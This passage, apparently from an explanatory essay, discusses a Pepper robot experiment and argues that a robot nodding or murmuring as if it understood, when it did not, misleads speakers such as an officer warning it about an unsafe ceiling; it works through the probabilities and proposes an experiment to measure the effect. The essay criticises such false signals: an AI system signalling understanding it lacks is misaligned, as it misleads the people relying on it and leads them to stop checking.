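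The men also got no explanation of what had gone wrong. They could have taken an interruption to mean that Pepper hadn't heard them or that it didn't care what they were saying, and a nodding robot may make the second interpretation more natural. If so, telling them about a faulty microphone might help them see the interruption as a technical fault rather than an insult. The explanation would have to be true, but in this experiment it would have been false because the operator was following a script.

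If a robot may signal understanding it lacks, its nods and murmurs are the most worrying part of its design, because speakers use a listener's nods to decide whether to say more. Suppose the officer warns the robot about the ceiling, and it understands such warnings 80% of the time. If it always nods, she learns nothing from a nod, and the chance that it understood is still 80%. If it nods after 95% of the warnings it understands and 10% of those it doesn't, a nod raises that chance to about 97% and the absence of a nod lowers it to about 18%, so she knows when to repeat herself. An automatic nod is harmful if it leads her to stop checking, and if she later discovers that the robot misunderstood her, she will have reason to doubt every earlier nod too.

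A short reply such as "yard, because the ceiling is unsafe" would be even safer, because she could check what the robot had understood before it moved. The Pepper experiment can't show how much false signals of understanding contributed to the loss of trust, because the expressive version also differed from the motionless one in its gestures and eye contact. Researchers could separate these effects by giving two groups the same animated robot, which nods at random for one group and only when it has understood for the other. They should then count how many misunderstandings people catch before the robot acts on them.
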